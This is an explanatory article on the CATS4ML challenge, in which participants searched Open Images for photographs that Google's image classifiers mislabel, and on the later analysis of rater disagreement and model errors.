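# CATS4ML: the challenge to find images that machine learning models misclassify

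## What gap in test data was CATS4ML meant to fill?

CATS4ML (Crowdsourcing Adverse Test Sets for Machine Learning) was a public competition to find photographs that image-recognition models mislabel with high confidence. Lora Aroyo and Praveen Paritosh of Google Research led it and announced it at HCOMP 2020, a conference on human computation and crowdsourcing. It ran from January to 30 April 2021. Participants searched Open Images, Google's public collection of about nine million photographs, for real, unaltered pictures that would fool the models. *cats4ml dataset*, the description that accompanies the resulting data, calls the challenge a first proof of concept for drawing such a test set from an existing dataset.

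An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns labels for what is in it. To build one, developers collect photographs that people have labelled, and a training procedure adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels. They usually collect at least tens of thousands of photographs for a label like "bird", according to *Is a picture of a bird a bird?* (Parrish, Hao and colleagues, 2024). The developers then run the model on a test set, which contains labelled photographs that it did not see in training. The model's accuracy is the share of test photographs on which it agrees with the human labels. The model also returns a confidence score with each label, which *Contradict the Machine* (Vandenhof and Law, 2019) describes as the typical way to convey how uncertain a model is about its prediction.

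An accuracy figure holds only for photographs like the ones in the test set. If every bird in the set is centered and well lit, a model can score very well and still fail on birds half hidden by leaves. ImageNet, for years the standard test in the field, has this problem. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) repeats a 2019 observation that ImageNet's test pictures tend to be simple, clear close-ups.

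*Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) showed how much an ordinary test set can miss. The researchers ran a standard model, ResNet-50, on unmodified photographs that users had uploaded. As *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021) recounts, they kept only the pictures that the model got wrong with high confidence. A second model, DenseNet-121, was right on about 2% of the 7,500 or so that remained, a drop of roughly 90%. The 2% doesn't estimate the model's accuracy in ordinary use, because the researchers kept only hard pictures. But DenseNet-121 was not used to choose them and still got nearly all of them wrong, so the two models evidently shared weaknesses that the ordinary test set had not exposed.

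### Errors that come with a warning, and errors that do not

Suppose two models label the same photograph of a small dog as "cat", one with 55% confidence and the other with 98%. For the first model, the photograph is a known unknown, an example on which the model is unsure, so its low confidence is a sign of a possible error. For the second, it is an unknown unknown, because the model is confident and wrong. A company that sends every label below 80% confidence to a human checker will catch the first mistake but miss the second.

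Researchers have a well-developed method for the first kind, called active learning. The model labels a large pool of pictures, the developers pick out those on which it is least certain, people supply the right labels, and the developers retrain the model with the new labels included. Aroyo and Paritosh (2021) use cats as an example in *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning*, the post that introduced the challenge to the public. A person is asked whether a photograph shows a cat only if the model is unsure. The 55% dog therefore goes near the front of the queue and the 98% dog near the back, so the labelling budget will run out before anyone checks the 98% dog.

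Another round of active learning may not correct a model's confident mistakes. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a model trained on pictures of black dogs and of white and brown cats. Colour alone separates the two groups perfectly, so the model may learn colour and ignore noses and whiskers. If so, it will label every white dog a cat with high confidence. Active learning asks people to label only the images the model is unsure about, so nobody labels a white dog, and the training data never includes the examples that would correct the model. *Iterative Human-in-the-Loop Discovery of Unknown Unknowns in Image Datasets* (Han, Dong and Demartini, 2021) reports a starker case, in which a model trained only on zebras, birds and trains labelled an aeroplane "bird" with a confidence of 0.999.

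Some confident errors are expected, however, even from a model whose confidence scores are accurate. If such a model labels 10,000 photographs at 98% confidence, about 200 of the labels will be wrong. *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence* (2018) therefore argues that testers should look for regions where confident errors occur more often than the confidence scores predict. A contest in which people hunt for failures can show that a model makes confident mistakes, but it can't show that the model is overconfident without also counting the confident correct labels around those mistakes.

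### The organisers' argument

Aroyo and Paritosh write that many test sets consist of items that are easy to judge, such as photographs whose subject anyone can identify, and so lack the natural ambiguity of real settings. *Data Excellence for AI* (Aroyo, Lease and colleagues, 2021) explains that when the people who label a picture disagree, dataset makers commonly remove the ambiguity by merging the votes into a single answer or dropping the picture. If three people vote for "muffin" and two vote against, the dataset records only "muffin".

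From this they infer that models become prone to "weak spots", classes of examples that a model cannot handle and that nobody notices because the test set contains none of them. This inference leaves out a step, since a test set does not teach a model anything, and the error about white dogs came from the training pictures. Test data affects a model indirectly, because developers keep the version that scores best and repair the failures they can see. They are unlikely to repair a failure that doesn't lower the test score. With this step added the inference is sound, but a better test set can only expose a weak spot, and removing it takes further work on the model or its training data.

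CATS4ML also relies on people being able to find what the test set lacks. Panos Ipeirotis, a data scientist at New York University, argued in an interview with the NYU Center for Data Science that machines implicitly assume a "closed world" made up of the data at hand, while people are much better at thinking of cases that the data might be missing. Aroyo and Paritosh conclude that developers should enlist people to look for such cases before the failures happen in use. Their slides for participants, *CATS4ML* (2021), call this "proactive" improvement of data, as opposed to "reactive" improvement. Paritosh (2021), in *Adversarial Test Set for Image Classification*, later explained that the search is urgent because unknown unknowns are a large risk when a model goes into service.

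The premise about people is the most open to challenge, because software can do part of the search. Lakkaraju and colleagues sort a model's confident predictions into groups of similar items with similar confidence. Their algorithm then asks a human judge a fixed number of questions, mostly about groups where it has already found errors and occasionally about the others. The method assumes that confident errors cluster together and that the recorded features of each item are informative enough to tell the clusters apart. Han and colleagues object that errors scattered thinly across the data will fall outside the groups that the algorithm favours. People do not depend on clusters in this way, but they cost more than software and get tired.

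CATS4ML was part of a wider campaign by the same researchers for what they call data excellence. Aroyo and colleagues complain that the field treats data as dull preparation for the real work on models. They want it to follow the example of software engineering, which adopted code reviews, shared standards and testing before release after decades of expensive failures. Nothing comparable exists for datasets. At a workshop held with HCOMP on 26 October 2020, the organisers proposed calling data "excellent" when it accurately represents a phenomenon, is collected, stored and used responsibly, can be maintained over time and reused across applications, and can predict and explain.

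They name four properties to work on. Maintainability is the upkeep of a dataset as it grows. Reliability is whether a second round of collection would give the same data. Validity is whether the data explain anything about the phenomenon outside the dataset, as when education researchers check school grades against later outcomes. Fidelity, the property CATS4ML fits most naturally, is how well the dataset represents reality. *DEW2020* (2020), the call for the Data Excellence Workshop, gives the example of a sentiment dataset whose sentences all come from Wikipedia. A model built on it may do poorly on news articles. Accuracy cannot reveal this kind of fault, because it measures only how well a model fits the dataset.

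### Beat the Machine

The idea of paying people to find confident errors was about ten years old. Lease and Paritosh (2022) say, in the abstract of a magazine version of *Data Excellence for AI*, that work by Joshua Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Foster Provost inspired CATS4ML. The three first described their system in a 2011 workshop paper, *Beat the Machine*, and published a journal version in 2015. The figures that follow come from the 2011 paper.

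The problem came from advertising. A firm uses a classifier to keep its clients' advertisements off web pages that contain hate speech. Fewer than one page in a thousand contains hate speech. Suppose the classifier is right 95% of the time on both hateful and harmless pages. Among 20,000 random pages, about 20 will be hateful, and the classifier will miss one of them. An inspector would have to check all 20,000 pages to find that miss, including about 1,000 harmless pages wrongly flagged as hateful.

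Attenberg and colleagues turned the search into a game. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, submitted web addresses that they expected the classifier to get wrong. They earned 1 cent for every five addresses and up to 50 cents for each error that trusted human judges confirmed. The first design worked badly. Workers waited minutes or hours to learn whether they had succeeded, so the researchers began showing them the classifier's decision immediately. Workers then submitted mostly harmless pages that the classifier had flagged, which were easy to find and of little interest, and some cheated by submitting random addresses and disputing whatever the classifier returned. The researchers responded by creating two separate tasks, one for harmless pages that the classifier flagged and one for harmful pages that it missed. Finally, they tied the bonus to the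 classifier's confidence, so that an error at nearly 100% confidence earned the full 50 cents and an error at 75% earned proportionally less.

The game was compared with the usual quality check, which divides the range of confidence scores into equal bands and draws the same number of pages at random from each. On a classifier for adult content, inspectors using this check found errors in 16% of the pages, while more than 25% of the players' submissions were errors. For hate speech, the figures were 9% and 27%. These rates somewhat overstate the game's advantage, because players saw the classifier's decision before choosing whether to submit a page, and the percentages leave out the time they spent on pages they discarded.

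The kind of error the players found is better evidence. In a quarter of the errors from the game, the classifier had passed the page as harmless with 100% confidence, while most of the errors from the random check were borderline cases. When the researchers trained a new model on some of the game's errors, it could sort the rest fairly well, which would be hard to explain if the errors were unrelated. It was of little use on the errors from the random check. So the players had found systematic gaps in the classifier that the standard procedure missed. It is less clear whether developers should train on such errors, and Attenberg and colleagues warn that giving extreme errors too much weight can ruin a model.

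The CATS4ML paper compares the challenge's players to "white hat" hackers, whom companies hire to break into their own systems. The players had no such expertise, but they still found images that were misclassified by models that did well on the usual measures.

### Why unaltered photographs, and why existing ones

By 2021, researchers knew many ways to fool an image classifier. The best known was to add computed noise to a picture, which changes the model's answer, often without changing what a person sees. Aroyo and Paritosh call the results "optical illusions for computers". They accept that these images reveal what an attacker could do, but they consider real pictures a better guide to failures in daily use, because ordinary users' photographs contain no such noise. Hendrycks and colleagues had already built a test set of real pictures, but they used an automatic filter to select them,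 whereas CATS4ML asked people to find them.

Another related project was Dynabench, a platform from Facebook's AI research group where people write new examples to fool a live model and see at once whether they succeeded. Aroyo and Paritosh describe CATS4ML as complementary to it. A person can write a sentence that fools a language model in a minute, but producing a photograph that fools an image model is harder. Han and colleagues, who cite CATS4ML, think it unrealistic to ask crowd workers to make new images, and say that even searching the web for suitable ones is hard to do at scale. CATS4ML avoids both difficulties by using a fixed public collection of images.

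CATS4ML participants could find only what Open Images already held, so a kind of scene that no one had uploaded would stay undiscovered. Beat the Machine had let players bring in any page on the web, which was the answer to the "closed world" that Ipeirotis complained of. But a fixed collection also limits how far a test can stray. Aroyo and colleagues report that participants at the 2020 workshop asked how to keep a dataset that people build against a model from drifting away from any reasonable picture of the original task, and left the question open.

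Another difficulty is that two of the organisers' aims could conflict. They wanted test sets to regain the natural ambiguity of the world, but they also wanted images that "humans can reliably interpret" and on which many models would confidently disagree. An unknown unknown requires a right answer, since otherwise the model cannot be wrong, and Attenberg and colleagues had assumed that the truth about each page would be beyond dispute once known. A photograph can meet both aims if it puzzles people at first glance but they agree about it after a second look. The aims conflict when careful people go on disagreeing, and paid raters later failed to reach a clear answer on more than a third of the image-label pairs that participants submitted.

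## How was the challenge run, and where did the models fail?

### Searching and scoring

The organisers selected 1.3 million photographs from Open Images and announced 24 labels for participants to work on. Open Images has about 20,000 labels, too many for anyone to search by hand. Parrish and colleagues, who later analysed the results, list 23: eight objects such as "canoe" and "croissant", nine roles and professions such as "nurse" and "bus driver", three events ("funeral", "Thanksgiving" and "graduation") and three abstract concepts. The organisers avoided sensitive subjects and deliberately included some vaguer labels, such as "athlete", which people in different cultures may apply differently.

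According to the slides for participants, *CATS4ML*, a participant opened an account on the challenge website, downloaded the data and browsed Open Images through its public search page. A machine had supplied most of the labels, so some of the photographs returned by a search for "muffin" might not contain one. The participant listed promising photographs in a file, each paired with a label, and uploaded it. Human raters then judged whether each label applied, and the organisers compared their judgements with the machine's. Participants learned their score only when the public leaderboard updated, whereas players of Beat the Machine had seen the classifier's decision at once. Participants could keep submitting, within a quota, until the challenge closed.

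An image-label pair scored if the raters' judgement of the label differed from the machine's. In the slides' example, the machine has labelled a photograph of a bagel "doughnut". The photograph scores if submitted as "doughnut", because the raters reject that label, and scores again as "bagel", because the raters accept that label but the machine doesn't. A photograph of a muffin submitted as "muffin" scores nothing if the machine also labels it "muffin".

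According to Aroyo and Paritosh, the machine's side of the comparison was an average score over several models, which can hide a confident mistake. Suppose raters see no muffin in a photograph, two models are 95% sure there is one, and four others put the chance at 10%. The average is 38%, so with a cutoff of 50% the machine's answer would be "no" and the participant would get no point for the two models' confident errors. Beat the Machine had offered a larger reward for a more confident error, but neither the slides nor the launch post mentions one for CATS4ML.

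### Who took part, and who checked the results

Ten people submitted pairs. Four were from the United States, two each from Australia and India, and one each from Japan and the Netherlands. Eight came from academia and two from industry. Together they submitted more than 14,000 pairs. Of these, 13,683 were valid, meaning the photograph came from Open Images and the label was on the list. Removing about 3,000 duplicates left 10,668 unique pairs.

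Participants chose which labels to work on, and 26% of the unique pairs were for "bird", while only 45 pairs were for "nurse". Parrish and colleagues think birds were popular partly because Open Images contains many of them, and partly because they are easy to browse for and people know how varied they can look. Any total for the whole set is therefore weighted towards birds and reflects the search habits of only ten people.

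The researchers then paid two separate groups of professional raters to examine the pairs. The first group had 41 members in the United States, India and Canada. Nineteen of them judged each pair by looking at the photograph and choosing an answer such as "Bird", "Not bird" or "Unable to tell". The group's members had no special training for the task, took 5.6 seconds per pair on average and could not change an answer afterwards.

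Two members of the research team next reviewed 2,035 pairs, about a fifth of the set, and listed reasons why the models had failed. The second group of raters, 56 people in the United States and India, used this list to examine 8,326 pairs on which at least one model had disagreed with the first group's majority or the first group had been badly split. Fourteen raters judged each pair. They saw the photograph, the label and the machine's prediction, and said whether the prediction was correct. If they thought it was wrong, they picked a main reason and could add a second. These raters read guidelines beforehand and could revise their answers.

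To combine the two rounds, the researchers converted the second group's answers into the form of the first. If the machine's answer for "child" was "no" and a rater called this a mistake, that counted as a vote that the photograph showed a child. A pair received a supermajority label, either "clear yes" or "clear no", when at least 66% of the raters agreed. For a pair that only the first group had rated, this meant at least 13 of the 19 votes. There were 4,300 clear yeses and 2,264 clear noes. The remaining 4,104 pairs were ambiguous, and the researchers left them out when counting the models' mistakes because these pairs had no agreed answer.

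### How often the models were wrong

Parrish and colleagues tested six of Google's image classifiers on the 6,564 pairs with a supermajority label. Google developed all six between 2015 and 2022 as variants of one design, InceptionV2. They include models used for versions 3 and 4 of Open Images. A model was "fooled" if its answer differed from the supermajority label.

| Models fooled | Share of the 6,564 pairs | Number of pairs |
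|---|---|---|
| None | 27.2% | 1,784 |
| One | 18.4% | 1,207 |
| Two | 21.7% | 1,426 |
| Three | 8.8% | 578 |
| Four | 7.2% | 472 |
| Five | 5.9% | 387 |
| All six | 10.8% | 710 |

72.8% of the pairs fooled at least one model, and 710 of them fooled all six. Two misprints may confuse readers who look up these figures. The 2024 paper gives the share that fooled four models as 2.7% instead of 7.2%. An earlier version by Parrish and colleagues has the correct 7.2%, but its text gives 18.4% as the share that fooled at least one model, when 18.4% fooled exactly one.

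By a rough calculation from the table, about 35% of the six models' answers across all 6,564 pairs were wrong. The average classifier therefore did no better on this set than a program that answered "yes" to every pair regardless of the photograph. That program would have been wrong on the 2,264 pairs where the answer was clearly no, which is 34% of the total.

The models' mistakes also overlapped heavily. If each model had been wrong on 35% of the pairs and their mistakes had been unrelated, all six would have been wrong on about 13 pairs. In fact, all six were wrong on 710. Models built to the same design are likely to share weaknesses, and some photographs may be hard for any model, but the counts aren't enough to separate these two causes.

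### Why they were wrong

The second group of raters chose from seven reasons, or "other". The next table covers the 4,671 pairs that this group examined and that at least one model misclassified. A reason counts for a pair if at least a quarter of the raters picked it, such as four out of fourteen. One pair can appear under several reasons.

| Reason | Example | All pairs | Pairs that fooled all six models |
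|---|---|---|---|
| Atypical depiction | A child shown in an unusual way, whom the machine missed | 1,768 | 234 |
| Misleading background | A bird that the machine missed because of its surroundings | 1,294 | 212 |
| Visual similarity | A bat that the machine took for a bird | 1,083 | 389 |
| Ambiguous label | "Construction worker", where people could read the label in different ways | 117 | 26 |
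| Artistic depiction | A drawing of a bird | 59 | 15 |
| Poor image quality | A flawed picture that the machine wrongly called a selfie | 45 | 10 |
| Object out of its usual context | An athlete without the usual background | 12 | 0 |
| Other | A smile that the machine missed for none of the reasons above | 1,035 | 125 |

In the 2024 paper's counts, visual similarity was the third most frequent reason for model errors, behind atypical depictions and misleading backgrounds, although the paper's text describes it as the most frequent. It ranked first among the pairs that fooled five or six models, but not among those that fooled two, three or four. Raters cited visual similarity for 15% of the pairs that fooled two models, and the share rose with each additional model fooled, reaching 55% for pairs that fooled all six. Atypical depictions accounted for 59% of the pairs that fooled two models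 and 33% of those that fooled all six. Developers who want to fix the errors that most of these classifiers share should therefore start with visually similar objects, even though atypical depictions caused more errors overall.

Raters seldom gave a reason for pairs that only one model got wrong. Visual similarity was again the most common reason, but they cited it for only 45 of 1,137 such pairs. They probably gave so few reasons because they saw only one machine prediction for each photograph, and that prediction was usually right when five of the six models were.

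Participants seem to have looked for different kinds of failure depending on the label. For "muffin", raters gave a clear no to 428 pairs and a clear yes to only 19, so participants had evidently searched for things that a machine would mistake for muffins. For "smile", raters gave 721 clear yeses and 53 clear noes, so participants had mostly looked for real smiles that a machine would miss. Four labels ("chopsticks", "canoe", "muffin" and "chef") supplied 81% of all the clear noes, and five others ("bird", "smile", "athlete", "lipstick" and "child") supplied 81% of the clear yeses. However, Parrish and colleagues do not report the models' errors by label, and participants were not always right about what would fool a machine.

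The reasons are also guesses. A rater who blames the background has seen the photograph but doesn't know how the model reached its answer. A researcher could test the guess by cropping out or replacing the background and checking whether the model's answer changes, but Parrish and colleagues did not run such an experiment. The "other" category covers more than a fifth of the pairs, which suggests that the list of reasons was also incomplete.

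### How much the counts can prove

The organisers wanted unknown unknowns, which are images that a model misclassifies with high confidence. But the published tables count wrong answers without recording confidence, so a model that narrowly preferred the wrong answer counts the same as one that was 99% sure of it. Agreement among the six models doesn't show that they were confident, because all six can be wrong while unsure. The set probably contains many unknown unknowns, but the figures don't show how many.

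CATS4ML also lacks the comparison with a random sample that Beat the Machine had. That would mean running the six models on random photographs from the same 1.3 million, with the same labels. A machine had supplied most of those labels, so a random sample might produce many errors too. Without this comparison, the 35% error rate can't be credited to the participants' skill.

The 35% doesn't show how often the classifiers fail in ordinary use, because the images were chosen for difficulty. In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) object more generally to tests built from models' failures. They were writing about language models, but the argument also applies to images. They write that examples current models get wrong are "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark, which is a standard test for comparing systems. A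 test made of such examples leaves out whatever the models already do well, so it no longer covers the whole task. It can also give a new model a higher score just because it makes different mistakes. If a test consists of photographs that fooled model A, model B may make as many mistakes as A but score far better, because the photographs that fool B are not in the test.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, found evidence for this worry. Using four English-language datasets and 18 models, they made each model in turn the "adversary", removed the questions that were easy for it and tested all the models on the rest. On one dataset, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, most models had scored between 80% and 90%. After filtering with the strongest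 adversary, none scored above 45%, and guessing would give about 33%. The models' ranking changed with the adversary, and a model did especially badly if it shared its origins with the adversary. The filtering also kept a disproportionate number of questions on which human annotators had disagreed.

CATS4ML avoids part of this criticism because participants could see the labels in Open Images but could not query the six models, and because the analysis keeps the 1,784 pairs that fooled none of them. The supermajority rule also removes the most disputed photographs from the count. The criticism does apply to the 710 pairs that fooled all six models. The six classifiers would score zero on a test made from these pairs, but nobody would learn anything from the score, because the pairs were selected for that result. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, points out that a test of this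 kind can be built against any model that ever makes a mistake, and that similar models will do badly on it whatever their ability. The six classifiers share a design, so a different kind of model might label many of the 710 pairs correctly.

The usual reply is that these sets are meant to find failures, not to measure ability, and the critics largely accept this. Bowman agrees that such tests help researchers understand the limits of models and their training data. Bowman and Dahl see a use for diagnostic sets that target particular kinds of failure, and for competitions that compare how hard it is to find errors in several systems. CATS4ML works best as a diagnostic set. For example, a developer can run a new classifier on the 428 photographs that raters agreed were not muffins and see which ones it labels as muffins.

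*Dynabench* (2021), the paper on Facebook's platform for fooling live models, goes further in defending adversarial tests, but with two conditions that CATS4ML did not meet. It recommends combining the tests with naturally collected data, so that an evaluation covers both the average case and the worst case. It also recommends finding the failures with models of many different designs, so that the test does not depend too closely on one model.

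### Later models and the released data

The newest of the six classifiers is from 2022, and nobody appears to have published a test of 2025 or 2026 models on the CATS4ML pairs. Bowman warns against assuming that newer systems share the failures of older ones. His example is a 2017 set of reading-comprehension questions that researchers altered to fool the systems of the time. The best of those systems scored 39 out of 100 on one version of the set, and a 2019 model scored 69.

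Something similar happened with the photographs that Hendrycks and colleagues collected. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) reports that many classifiers with less than 80% accuracy on the ordinary ImageNet test got almost none of these photographs right. Among classifiers above 80%, accuracy on the photographs rose quickly. The failures that CATS4ML found may have faded in the same way, but this is an untested guess.

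The organisers released the pairs on GitHub, a site for sharing code and data, each with a combined verdict from five human annotations. Parrish and colleagues promised to add the ratings from their two later rounds. The dataset has attracted little notice, however. Five GitHub users have starred it, according to Gitstar Ranking, which ranks projects by their number of stars.

A fuller account of the failures may exist. Google lists a paper by Paritosh on the lessons of the challenge under NeurIPS 2021, a leading machine learning conference. The abstract mentions a set of failure modes drawn from 13,000 submissions and a "black-swan benchmark test set". Google's page has only the abstract, and the full paper does not seem to be public. *Wikibench* (2024), a paper on evaluation data for Wikipedia, cites it without naming a venue. Parrish and colleagues do not cite it, although Aroyo was one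 of them.

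## Why did people disagree about so many of the images?

Aroyo and Paritosh wanted photographs that people could interpret reliably, but 4,104 of the 10,668 unique pairs (38.5%) were ambiguous. That share varied widely by label, as a selection from the counts by Parrish and colleagues shows.

| Label | Pairs | Ambiguous pairs | Share ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coach | 215 | 187 | 87% |
| Thanksgiving | 94 | 78 | 83% |
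| Funeral | 145 | 98 | 68% |
| Bird | 2,781 | 1,433 | 52% |
| Lipstick | 936 | 465 | 50% |
| Canoe | 933 | 382 | 41% |
| Child | 504 | 88 | 17% |
| Athlete | 767 | 123 | 16% |
| Chopsticks | 877 | 67 | 8% |
| Graduation | 55 | 3 | 5% |

The label "bird" accounted for about a third of the ambiguous pairs, mostly because participants submitted so many birds. Among pairs with other labels, 34% were ambiguous. Raters settled more than 80% of the "athlete" and "child" pairs, which the organisers had expected to be open to interpretation, but only about half of the "bird" pairs. Participants were looking for difficult pictures, so the 52% figure for birds does not apply to bird photographs in general.

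A pair could be ambiguous because raters split between yes and no, or because many of them were unsure. In the first round, "unsure" was the most common answer for 2,039 pairs, or 19% of the set, although both versions of the paper give the figure as 21.5%. Many labelling forms offer only yes and no, which would have forced these raters to guess.

### What the picture leaves open

One photograph submitted as "Thanksgiving" shows a meal that could be a Thanksgiving dinner or any other festive dinner. Half of the American raters were unsure about it, as were 60% of the Canadians and 75% of the Indians. Another shows people in white coats who may be physicians or have another job that requires a lab coat. The correct label depends on the date of the meal or the people's jobs, which the photographs don't show.

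People also disagree about whether the word "bird" covers a painting of a bird, even though everyone can see what the painting shows. Parrish and colleagues found the same problem with a sports team's bird mascot and a whole roast chicken. The right answer depends on the purpose of the label. Someone checking pictures of food for poultry would want the roast chicken included, but someone searching a photo collection for wildlife would not.

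### Raters in different countries

For one drawing of a bird, 92% of American raters accepted the label "bird", while 86% of Indian raters were unsure. Of the Canadian raters, 40% accepted it and 60% were unsure. These percentages come from very few people. Each image-label pair had seven Indian raters, so 86% is six people. A figure of 92% is possible only with at least 12 American raters, although the design called for seven. Parrish and colleagues chose the example from pairs on which the countries differed, so it shows that such differences occur but not how often.

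The paper measured agreement across the whole set with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ. Dₒ is how often two raters disagree about the same pair, and Dₑ is how often two answers picked at random from the whole set would disagree. The first round's alpha was 0.47. Alpha would be about that if, for example, raters disagreed about the same pair 30% of the time and random answers disagreed 57% of the time (1 − 0.30/0.57).

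*Cross-replication Reliability* (Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo, 2021) cites a widely used scale on which agreement of 0.41 to 0.60 counts as "moderate", and notes that journals typically expect 0.6. It describes fixed thresholds as too strict for crowdsourced data, such as ratings of toxic online comments, where agreement runs between 0.2 and 0.4. Agreement of 0.47 is respectable by comparison, though the raters here were judging whether images showed things like canoes and muffins, which should be less subjective than judging toxicity.

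Within countries, first-round alpha was 0.57 for India and 0.38 for Canada, though the Canadian figure is based on only five people. For the United States, it was 0.57 in the 2024 paper and 0.53 in the earlier version by Parrish and colleagues. Agreement between countries was 0.54 for India and the United States, 0.51 for the United States and Canada, and 0.47 for India and Canada. Parrish and colleagues conclude that Indian and American raters agreed with each other more than either group did with the Canadians.

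However, a group whose raters disagree among themselves cannot agree closely with another group. Wong and colleagues correct for this by dividing the agreement between two groups by √(A × B), where A and B are the levels of agreement within each group. A result near 1 means that the groups differ no more than their internal disagreement would predict. With an American alpha of 0.53, the result is 0.98 for India and the United States, 1.00 for India and Canada, and 1.13 for the United States and Canada. These results are approximate because Wong and colleagues use a slightly different measure from alpha, and estimation error can produce values above 1. Still, they suggest that the low Canadian figures reflect disagreement among the five Canadians more than a difference between countries.

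### Asking whether the machine was right

Second-round raters had to judge the machine's answer, which could make a large difference. In the first round, 3 of 19 raters (16%) said that a photograph submitted as "canoe" showed a canoe. The machine had classified it as a canoe, and 10 of the 14 second-round raters (71%) agreed. The machine had classified a "lipstick" photograph as not showing lipstick, and the share of raters who saw lipstick fell from 68% in the first round to 29% in the second.

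Parrish and colleagues print six such examples, one picked at random for each way a pair could change category. In five, the raters moved toward the machine's answer. In the sixth, a picture of a bird, the share of "yes" answers rose from 32% to 93%, but the two versions of the paper differ on whether the machine's answer was yes or no.

Across the pairs that both groups rated, 35.8% changed category between rounds. Only 15 pairs switched between a clear yes and a clear no. Another 1,886 went from ambiguous to clear and 1,078 from clear to ambiguous, so the second group left fewer of these pairs ambiguous than the first, 2,865 against 3,673. Yet alpha in the second round was only 0.20, which counts as "slight" on the scale.

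These two results can both be true. The second round left out 2,342 pairs, most of them easy, and removing easy pairs lowers agreement. Alpha also drops when most answers are the same. If 90% of all answers were "yes", random answers would disagree only 18% of the time, and raters who agreed about the same pair 86% of the time would score just 0.2. In the second round, clear yeses outnumbered clear noes by more than three to one. Wong and colleagues warn that an agreement score combines the effects of item difficulty, the balance of answers, the guidelines and the raters' skill. The fall from 0.47 to 0.20 therefore can't be attributed to the question alone.

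Later experiments make it plausible that the machine's answer swayed people. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had 410 people label themes in excerpts from community conversations, some with suggestions from a language model and some without. People who saw suggestions adopted many of them, which changed the distribution of labels. When the researchers used those labels to score the language model, its measured performance rose significantly.

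The second-round form may have added to the effect, because only raters who called the machine wrong had to choose a reason. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Those who had to correct each error they flagged accepted more wrong figures than those who only had to flag errors.

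By contrast, *More Than Sum of Its Parts* (2026), a study of hateful posts that combine text and images, concluded from a smaller test that hints from a model had a negligible influence on annotators. When annotators labelled 500 posts without hints, their agreement was 0.57, against 0.59 with hints. But the hints could have moved annotators toward the model's answers without much changing how often they agreed with each other.

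Besides the machine's answer, the two rounds of CATS4ML differed in their raters, instructions and rules about revising answers. To isolate the effect of the machine's answer, researchers would have to randomly assign raters to see a yes, a no or nothing from the machine, and keep everything else the same.

### How much each factor mattered

Parrish and colleagues tried to compare the three sources of disagreement: the question, the label and the rater's country. Some people answer "unsure" more readily than others, so the researchers first removed the variation they could predict from each rater's habits. Together, the three factors explained 15.9% of the remaining variation. The question explained 7.9% that the other two factors could not, and the equivalent figures were 5.7% for the label and 1.0% for the country. Much of the unexplained 84% may come from the individual photographs, because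 the analysis included their labels but nothing else about them.

In a separate test, each factor improved predictions of the raters' answers by more than chance would (p < 0.001). The country effect is therefore real but small on average. The figures for country and question may be too low. Each rater lived in one country and worked in only one round, so removing the effect of individual habits also removed some of what raters in the same country or round had in common.

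The ranking of question above label is less secure. The separate test used AIC, a score that falls as a statistical model fits better. Adding the label lowered it by about 7,600, while adding the question lowered it by 42 and the country by 35. Letting the effect of each factor depend on the others lowered it by a further 10,400, so these interactions were strong. A small average effect of country could therefore hide a large one on a few labels. The earlier paper by Parrish and colleagues didn't analyze these interactions and lists this as a limitation.

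### What this does to the models' scores

At least 4,222 of the 6,564 clear labels used to judge the six classifiers (64%) include votes from people who had seen a machine's answer, because only 2,342 pairs skipped the second round. Those people cast 14 of the 33 votes on each pair that went through both rounds, and they voted on 98% of the pairs that count as an error for at least one model.

If these raters leaned toward the answer they saw, the published counts make models that gave that answer look more accurate than they are, and models that gave the opposite answer look less accurate. Scoring the models against the first group's answers alone would show how much this matters, but Parrish and colleagues report only the combined result.

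Merging the rounds can also create ambiguity. Adding up the votes on the canoe photograph gives 13 yes, 17 no and 3 unsure. Neither side reaches 66%, so the pair becomes ambiguous even though each group's votes had been clear.

### The recommendations

Parrish and colleagues recommend that developers recruit raters from the communities a model will affect. They also advise developers to assume that every labelling task involves some subjectivity, because no single "gold standard" can exist, and to measure ambiguity by tracking how answers differ between sessions, interfaces and groups of raters.

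The strongest case is for measuring ambiguity. More than a third of the categories changed when the set-up changed, and nobody would have learned this from a single round.

The data give much weaker support to recruiting raters from affected communities. The raters came from three countries, and the researchers recorded nothing else about their backgrounds. The drawings of birds show that a rater's country can matter for particular pictures, but the average effect was small. The study didn't test whether labels from an affected community make a model work better for that community. There may be good reasons for the policy outside these results, such as fairness.

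Raters agreed on 61.5% of a set that participants had filled with difficult pictures, and on 52 of the 55 graduation pairs, so the claim that no gold standard can exist goes too far. Parrish and colleagues also needed agreed answers to say that any model was wrong. Their more modest point, that developers should not assume agreement without checking, holds up well. They expect more disagreement for labels such as "violence", which CATS4ML did not include.

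### Would clearer definitions have helped?

Some of the disagreement may have come from the instructions. "Coach" can mean a sports trainer or a bus, and a one-line definition would settle which one was meant. *In Search of Ambiguity* (Pradhan, Schaekermann and Lease, 2021) argues that a picture is ambiguous only in relation to the labeling guidelines. The researchers asked crowd workers "Is there a dog in this image?" and scored the answers against what the person requesting the labels had in mind. In one version, cartoons did not count as dogs, but wolves and foxes did, because the labels were meant for a system that avoids animals.

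Workers gave the intended answer for 62% of cartoon dogs without examples, and for 98% to 100% after seeing examples or short descriptions of borderline cases. Accuracy on wolves and foxes stayed lower, rising from 37% to between 44% and 74%. Pradhan and colleagues think that telling such animals apart takes knowledge that workers can't get from a few examples. The study was small, with 40 images and nine workers for each form of the instructions, but the gain on cartoons is directly relevant to the painted birds in CATS4ML.

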